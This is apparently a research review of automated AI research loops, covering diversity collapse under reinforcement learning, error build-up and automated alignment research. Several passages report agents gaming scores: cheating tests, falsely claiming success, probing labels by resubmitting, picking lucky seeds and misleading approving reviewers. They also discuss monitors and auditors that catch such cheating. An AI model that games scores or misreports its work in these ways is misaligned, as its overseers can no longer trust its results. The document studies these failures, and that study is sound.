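Choosing a research question is even harder to turn into a proxy task, because whoever builds the task has to choose a question first. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open scientific problems, but scientists set the conditions for success beforehand. A language model grades each submission for progress and, separately, for conduct that would make the results untrustworthy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), people still chose the questions, which came from unpublished conference submissions, but the original authors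 reviewed the agents' papers in place of automatic scoring. These reviewers knew the subject well enough to notice problems that no test had anticipated, but a training loop would need thousands of such reviews.

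## Does training on accepted ideas narrow what a model proposes?

A model trained on scores for research ideas could come to propose the same few ideas repeatedly, even if every score were accurate. The clearest example of this diversity collapse comes from Si and colleagues, who used their automatic executor to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Two ideas take over

Si and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-30B to propose improvements to the two baselines from their search. At each step, the model wrote 128 ideas for nanoGPT or 256 for the mathematics problem. The executor tested them all in parallel, so one nanoGPT step needed 1,024 GPUs. The reward was the score from the search (accuracy or 1 ÷ loss), or zero if an idea's code failed.

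The average reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 steps in mathematics and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 steps in nanoGPT. The reward of the best idea in each batch fluctuated, with no clear upward trend.

Both final averages were below what the unmodified baselines would score (0.480 and 0.307), because failures counted as zero. If every nanoGPT idea that ran had only matched the baseline, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would explain the whole gain. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how to propose ideas that don't crash.

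Two simple nanoGPT ideas together made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. One replaces RMSNorm, the baseline's method of rescaling values inside the network, with LayerNorm, a similar method. The other averages the model's parameters over the course of training.

The model's reasoning also became much shorter, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often makes it longer. Over the first 20 steps, ideas that followed the longest reasoning were less likely to run successfully than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning tends to produce complicated ideas, which fail more often, so the reward favours shorter reasoning.

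### Why common ideas crowd out rare ones

Failed code explains why simple ideas beat complicated ones, but a model can also narrow when several types of output are equally good. Rad and colleagues derive how this happens under GRPO. If y is one type's share of the correct outputs, the share changes at this rate:

dy/dt = κ × y × (y − S)

Here S is the sum of the types' squared shares, and κ is positive whenever the verifier's J is positive. Suppose three equally good types have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then S is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first type grows and the other two shrink. As it grows, S rises and the others fall further behind. Eventually only the type that was most common at the start remains.

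Training reinforces a correct type each time it appears in a batch, so common types are reinforced more. A perfect verifier can't prevent this because it gives every correct type the same reward. A better verifier can speed this up, since κ is proportional to J when the other terms stay the same.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, observed this narrowing in a model that proposes changes to a recommender system. They sorted its ideas into families of methods and trained it separately with three verifiers, which picked the better of two ideas 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. After training, the largest family made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the model's ideas, respectively. Balancing the number of training examples from each family made little difference.

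The narrowing was hard to see in the wording, where measures of variety changed by only 2% to 8%, compared with 18% to 29% for measures of variety in method.

A research loop's proposals can also narrow when the proposer isn't trained. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, had Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly edit training programs and kept the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%, although the edited code looked as varied as before. Other useful edits evidently remained, because a modified version of the loop that preserved more kinds of edit improved the score almost as much.

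### Why this costs more in research

A model loses little by always using the same method when any correct answer is enough. Research depends more on the best idea, and proposing an idea that is already part of the recipe adds nothing.

Si and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the loss of variety lowers the quality of the best idea. If we count each of the two common ideas once and assume all the other proposals are different, a batch contained 79 distinct ideas at the start and 11 at the end. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 79 ideas is expected to be about 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 11 about 1.6. The average idea would have to improve by about 0.8 standard deviations to keep the best one at the same level.

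The loss can also grow over time as the favoured method runs out of improvements. Zou and colleagues simulated this with real improvements from the nanoGPT speedrun. In each round, they picked a method family according to how often a trained model proposed it, then awarded the largest unused gain from that family. After 30 rounds, a model trained to keep its methods varied had a total gain 25% larger than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The simulation assumes that a model always finds the best remaining improvement in a family, which a real model wouldn't always do.

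### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Narrowing would matter less if training also taught the model to find solutions it could not find before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and researchers have disagreed about the question since. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

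Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the untrained model's reasoning on the school problems it solved least often. For 24 of 25, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. They concluded that RLVR makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, while training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also reports that training rarely enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It attributes most of the gains to greater reliability and to finishing within the length limit.

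*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that improving a model's average performance makes it worse on at least one problem, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. The result holds, for example, if every strategy is the only one that works on some problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without any loss. The proof also treats training as reweighting a fixed list of strategies, as Rad and colleagues' equation does, so neither can show whether a model could develop a new strategy.

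Experiments on combining skills suggest that it can. In the number game Countdown, players use arithmetic to turn given numbers into a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed from a small model's training set every puzzle with solutions of the form A/B + C or longer solutions built on that form. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, the model could still solve puzzles of the removed kind. Before this training, the model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the right puzzles.

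In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested models on combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught the models to do this only if they could already use each kind of fact separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly concludes from other experiments that a model may learn to solve a problem it has never solved if it already has the necessary component skills.

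*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR merely strengthens the original model's preferences. On 120 hard competition problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sampling that favoured the original model's most probable answers gave no consistent improvement. The two models' first choices differed at roughly 4% of positions. Generating solutions with the original model, but using the trained model's choice at those positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 attempts, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so some of the variety lost in training did not have to be lost to improve accuracy.

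*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained an image classifier on digits, some much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on common digits reduced the range of images the classifier could identify correctly within several attempts. Training on rare digits widened that range at first, then reduced it as the classifier forgot the common ones. In experiments with language models, training on hard problems also added abilities, but prolonged training on them made the models forget how to solve easy ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in a subject the model already knows well, such as mathematics, but the model has less to forget in an unfamiliar subject.

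*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that hard problems can help only if the model sometimes solves them. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tested a small model on 90 competition problems, with up to 256 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems solved from 57.8% to 60.0%, and adding guidance from a teacher raised it to 70.0%.

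Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than repeat the answers a model already gives most often, but it needs some successes to build on, and in research there may be none. An idea that Qwen3-30B proposed once in a million attempts would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing among the roughly 8,800 proposals in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT run. Training would almost certainly have had no chance to reinforce it, even though the model could already produce it.

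### Rewarding different methods

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics problem, and stopped each early because they saw no clear gain:

- They added ideas from the previous step, with their results, to the prompt. Early performance did not improve noticeably.
- They gave a bonus for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those from the previous step. The ideas stayed about as varied in wording, but their results were not much better than without the penalty.

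Zou and colleagues' findings may explain the third result, since ideas can use different words for the same method. LM2LM's diversity bonus avoids this by comparing general approaches. Zou and colleagues also work with method families, but they adjust the reward according to how well each family usually scores:

adjusted reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here φ is how far the family's usual reward is above or below the average for all families, s is the spread of rewards in the current batch, and β sets how strong the correction is. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward. Otherwise, the correction could penalise an excellent idea just because similar ideas also tend to do well.

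The method was tested on past speedrun improvements. For each one, a small model wrote eight ideas, and a program checked whether any belonged to the same family as the real improvement.

| Training | Largest family's share | At least one of eight ideas in the right family |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 69.6% |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied word choice | 64.3% | 78.3% |
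| GRPO with the family correction | 33.5% | 91.3% |

The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test of only 23 cases, so the correction's lead over GRPO would be five cases. Choosing the right family also doesn't guarantee a useful idea. When Zou and colleagues ran the ideas on a real recommender system, the chance that at least one of the top three helped rose from 79% to 83% with the correction, but the chance that the top idea helped rose only from 68% to 69%.

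### Rewarding the best of a group

Another remedy is to train for the best result instead of the average. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) does this while the model works on a single problem. Its objective, written out in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), is:

objective = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to zero, this is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose a safe proposer always earns 1, while a bold one earns 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe one has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. But with β = 5, the bold one scores about 2.5 and the safe one still scores 1.

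This objective allows many failures but doesn't require the successes to differ, so once the model finds one very good idea, copies of it also score highly. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large β can reduce exploration of ideas that score poorly now but might lead to better ones, and adds a bonus for results that a second model predicts poorly. Favouring the maximum also gives more weight to lucky results when experiments are noisy.

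### Keeping an archive

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* also keeps an archive of earlier solutions. To choose one to develop further, it scores each solution by the best result reached from it, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It can therefore go back to a promising solution even after others have produced better results.

He et al. gave their loop a memory of the last 200 accepted edits to keep it from repeating itself. The loop rejects new edits whose descriptions closely resemble any of these, and it favours kinds of edit that have been rare lately. Every ten rounds, a separate check undoes recent changes if they have improved the loop's own score much more than its scores on other tests. The table shows averages after 300 rounds, with final results measured on tests that no part of the loop had used.

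| Version | Gain on the loop's own score (ordinary loop = 1) | Share of the gain that held up on unused tests | Fall in the number of kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 1.00 | 41% | 68% |
| With the separate check | 0.95 | 62% | 55% |
| With memory and preference for rare kinds | 0.99 | 67% | 28% |
| With all three | 0.98 | 74% | 21% |

Increasing the randomness of the proposer's output barely helped in the experiment by He and colleagues, just as rewarding varied word choice did little to widen the range of methods in Zou and colleagues' experiment. He and colleagues also picked edits at random from a list the model had written in the first round. On the tests used for the separate check, these edits achieved between 81% and 98% of the ordinary loop's gains, depending on the task. Hundreds of rounds of feedback therefore added surprisingly little to performance measured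 outside the loop's own score.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests developing several leading designs in parallel and reserving one in every few experiments for a mechanism the agent hasn't tried. The paper bases these proposals on problems in a single run and does not test them.

### Using several different models

Sharing ideas among different models might prevent narrowing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested a simpler version of this with small language models trained on Wikipedia text. Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. After every round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it again for the next round of training.

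A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but then got worse quickly. Four models had the best average performance over ten rounds. Sixteen models did badly at first because each had little text to learn from, but they improved over time. When the models were larger, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round hardly changed the best number of models.

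This is indirect evidence for research loops, because the experiment had no verifier and measured how well models predicted ordinary text. Each model in a larger group also trained on less generated text, which can itself slow the decline. Hodel and West's further tests suggest that this doesn't explain the whole benefit.

### When everyone uses similar models

If ten laboratories' models each concentrate on one method, the field can stay varied only if those methods differ. Models from different companies may be less varied than their number suggests. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80%. When models didn't give the most common answer, they often agreed on the second most common. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments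 other than ketchup.

The models' answers were more alike than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. In the training pipelines that Parikh could examine, fine-tuning on example responses, which came before reinforcement learning, caused the largest shift towards the common answers. The models used in a field could therefore propose similar ideas from the start, even if no laboratory had trained them on accepted research ideas.

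One-word answers are very different from research proposals, but there is some evidence from research tasks too. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, almost all of the 18 models found similar ideas. As their loop narrowed, He and colleagues also saw the descriptions of edits grow closer to published machine learning abstracts. If several laboratories' loops narrowed in this way, they could converge on the same familiar methods without sharing any data. The similarity to published abstracts doesn't prove that the model was recalling papers, though, because people can describe a new method in familiar terms.

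The evidence about people is less direct. Parikh cites two experiments. In one, writers who used GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more alike. In the other, people who had a language model's help came up with more similar ideas and didn't notice. Neither experiment measured whether a scientific field narrows over the years as its researchers rely on the same few models.

A laboratory can count the method families in its own model's proposals and correct an imbalance, but those counts don't show whether other laboratories have made the same choices. Hodel and West recommend tracking how similar models are to one another, because benchmarks of short-term performance could miss a gradual loss of variety across the field.

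## Which errors would build up in a research loop, and could they be caught later?

A research loop that keeps proposing the same few methods wastes effort, but one that trains on false findings also passes them on to later rounds. The damage from those findings depends on whether anyone can identify them later.

Errors in formal mathematics are easy to catch later. If somebody discovered a bug in Lean's kernel, mathematicians could fix it, rerun the checker on all of Mathlib and get a list of the proofs that fail. Each proof refers to the earlier results it uses, so a program could also list every result that depends on a faulty one.

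Machine learning research has no such record. A false finding, such as "this optimizer doesn't help", can determine which experiments are run next, enter the prompts that agents read and become a training example before anyone repeats the experiment. In one version of LM2LM, a single lucky result was enough to spread a harmful change. The risk grows as experiments rely on more earlier findings. If 5% of accepted findings are false and a new experiment relies on ten of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false.

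Peer review lets many errors through as well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over published machine learning papers and counted an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, most often in mathematics and formulas. Some of these may be false alarms. Longer papers also give the checker more to find, but the count rose even when the check covered only the first ten pages.

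### The case against automating alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about such errors in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents doing the research have no secret goals either, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

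1. Some of the necessary tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people judge them badly in consistent ways. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real question.
2. Agents learn these tasks from human approval. Training therefore removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
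3. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for secret goals in a file called scheming_test.py, which gives the test away to the model taking it. Agents produce more work than people can read carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.
4. The agents share parameters, training data and training methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
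5. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Alignment research can't rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

If all this is right, agents have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval can't teach them to. Bowkis and colleagues see two other ways to train them. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they couldn't confirm that it had without being able to judge the hard task. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods don't specify how to combine the easier judgements when the evidence is correlated.

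Correlated errors can make an assessment wrong even if every paper behind it is careful. Suppose ten papers each find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

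The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that reviewers would miss many serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. The example shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but it doesn't show how often reviewers would be wrong about AI-written research. The evidence that agents produce misleading work is stronger. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch.

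### Does capabilities research correct itself?

Bowkis and colleagues think research on making models more capable is in a better position because it mostly targets things that are easy to measure. Developers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

That seems right for a finished model. A laboratory that adopts a useless optimizer will eventually train a large model with it and notice that nothing improved. The claim is less convincing for the hundreds of small findings that come before. A bug can raise a score, a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and a good idea rejected after one unlucky run may never be tested again.

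Agents also game capability benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train a language model, had to audit their leaderboard again because agents had cheated. The agents had built training data around the test questions, trained on the output of outside models, and submitted ready-made chat models instead of training the one they were given. Li and colleagues warn that developers also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so any cheating that goes undetected is trained into the next model.

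Capabilities research can therefore build up the same kinds of error. The larger difference is in the harm an error does if it is found late, which for a bad optimizer is mostly wasted computing.

### Nine agents and one score

Two studies have tested automated researchers on alignment problems that do have a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers to learn from. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

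PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student would score 80% with correct labels, and it actually scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a separate server as often as they liked. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

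Each agent started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, as you would expect if copies of one model make correlated choices.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method used in that trial had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the best method may not have been tested there.

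The agents also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which programs came from the same model, and which models were more often right.
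- Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted and watched whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct label.

Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on data from a different source, so the usual test for shortcuts missed them.

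Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and recommends that people inspect methods as well as results. Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods much quicker to understand than to invent, so people can do this for now. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. But Wen and colleagues also propose training future agents on the full logs of this kind of research. The logs would include the failed experiments that papers usually leave out, but also every successful trick for fooling the server, unless somebody labelled or removed the tricks first.

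### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a setting that was harder to game. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten problems, such as deception, flattering the user's opinions, or obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). The teams had up to 48 hours to propose ways to retrain a small open model in about 30 minutes on one GPU. They handed in the trained model itself and never saw the test questions. A method's score was the geometric mean of its gains on three to five benchmarks, so it had to improve all of them to score above zero.

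For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also mostly worked in Petri, an audit in which one language model creates situations to provoke the bad behaviour and grades the response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the top method lowered the grade from 8.7 to 2.1.

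For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

In further tests, the results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard had an audit grade of 5.4 and the winner had 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained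 model. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may have improved little except the score, though Chen and colleagues caution that they audited too few methods to be sure.

The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but its test of instruction following could only detect drops of about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered that score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance. If the methods had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because some of the methods share a starting model. The damage is clear only when the results are examined together, so an automatic check of one method at a time misses it.

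A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved making training data resemble a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the reviewer that approved each method (a few did more than one). None of these became a reported result. But 2.4% is a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the code and confirmed the cheating, and another Claude model ran and graded the Petri audits. An error that Claude models all tend to miss could have passed every stage except the benchmarks scored by a fixed rule.

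In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet had been working to raise that score, so the trial doesn't show how the model would do on a test nobody had optimised for.

Both studies are good evidence that agents can do alignment research when a benchmark defines success. Neither is evidence against the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which is about tasks without such a benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people already knew how to measure, and they list unknown failures first among the dangers of letting AI systems train each other.

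### Tracing and repeating findings

A research loop could still keep a record closer to Lean's. For every training example, the developer would store the code, data, seeds and verifier behind the result, along with the earlier findings the proposer had read. Chen and colleagues did part of this. Each agent described its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze the text before any result came in, so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards. Approval applied only to the exact code the monitor had read.

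When a finding turns out to be false, such records show which experiments relied on it. To remove its effect from a model that has already trained on it, the developer would have to return to an earlier version and train again without the bad examples, which is expensive if the error is old.

Somebody also has to discover that the finding is false. Rerunning the same code with new seeds exposes lucky results but repeats any bugs, so a real replication needs new code and preferably new data. Few findings would get one. Suppose a loop has accepted 1,000 findings, of which 50 are false, and researchers replicate 100 at random. If every replication gives the right answer, they will find about five of the false ones. They could then estimate the error rate roughly, at between 2% and 11%, but about 45 false findings would remain. Researchers would do better to start with the findings that the most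 later experiments depend on, and keep a smaller random sample for estimating the error rate.

### Who should do the auditing?

Reviewing a paper takes less work than replicating its findings. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the benefit came from using different systems. Pooling the reviews would also pool their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't match a planted error were right.

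All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something necessary. This is worrying for a research loop because some of the easiest ways to cheat are omissions. For example, an agent can try 50 seeds and report the best one without mentioning the others, and every sentence in its paper can still be true.

A complete log would include the other 49 runs, but an auditor would still have to find them. Li and colleagues tested AI auditors on HackBench, 169 logs of machine learning research that contain cheating, most of it inserted by the researchers. The typical log has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands in a log, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the cheating. Every log contains cheating, so we can't tell how often it would accuse an honest agent.

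An auditor from a different family of models should have different blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps by comparing the judgements of 15 open models on simple true or false claims. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

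p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the effect is small. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Replacing one of them with a model that wrongly accepts only 10% reduces the shared errors to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation. An accurate auditor is therefore more useful than an unrelated one. However, the two goals conflict to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines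 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

To succeed, an audit has to change the agents' behavior as well as correct the record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 94% of coding agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. In a later test, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

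Human auditors' errors are the least correlated with the AI's, but human auditors are also by far the most expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs. An hour of expert review for each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $240,000. Developers could afford expert review for a few dozen heavily used findings and for a random sample of what the AI auditors had passed, which is the only way to learn what those auditors miss.
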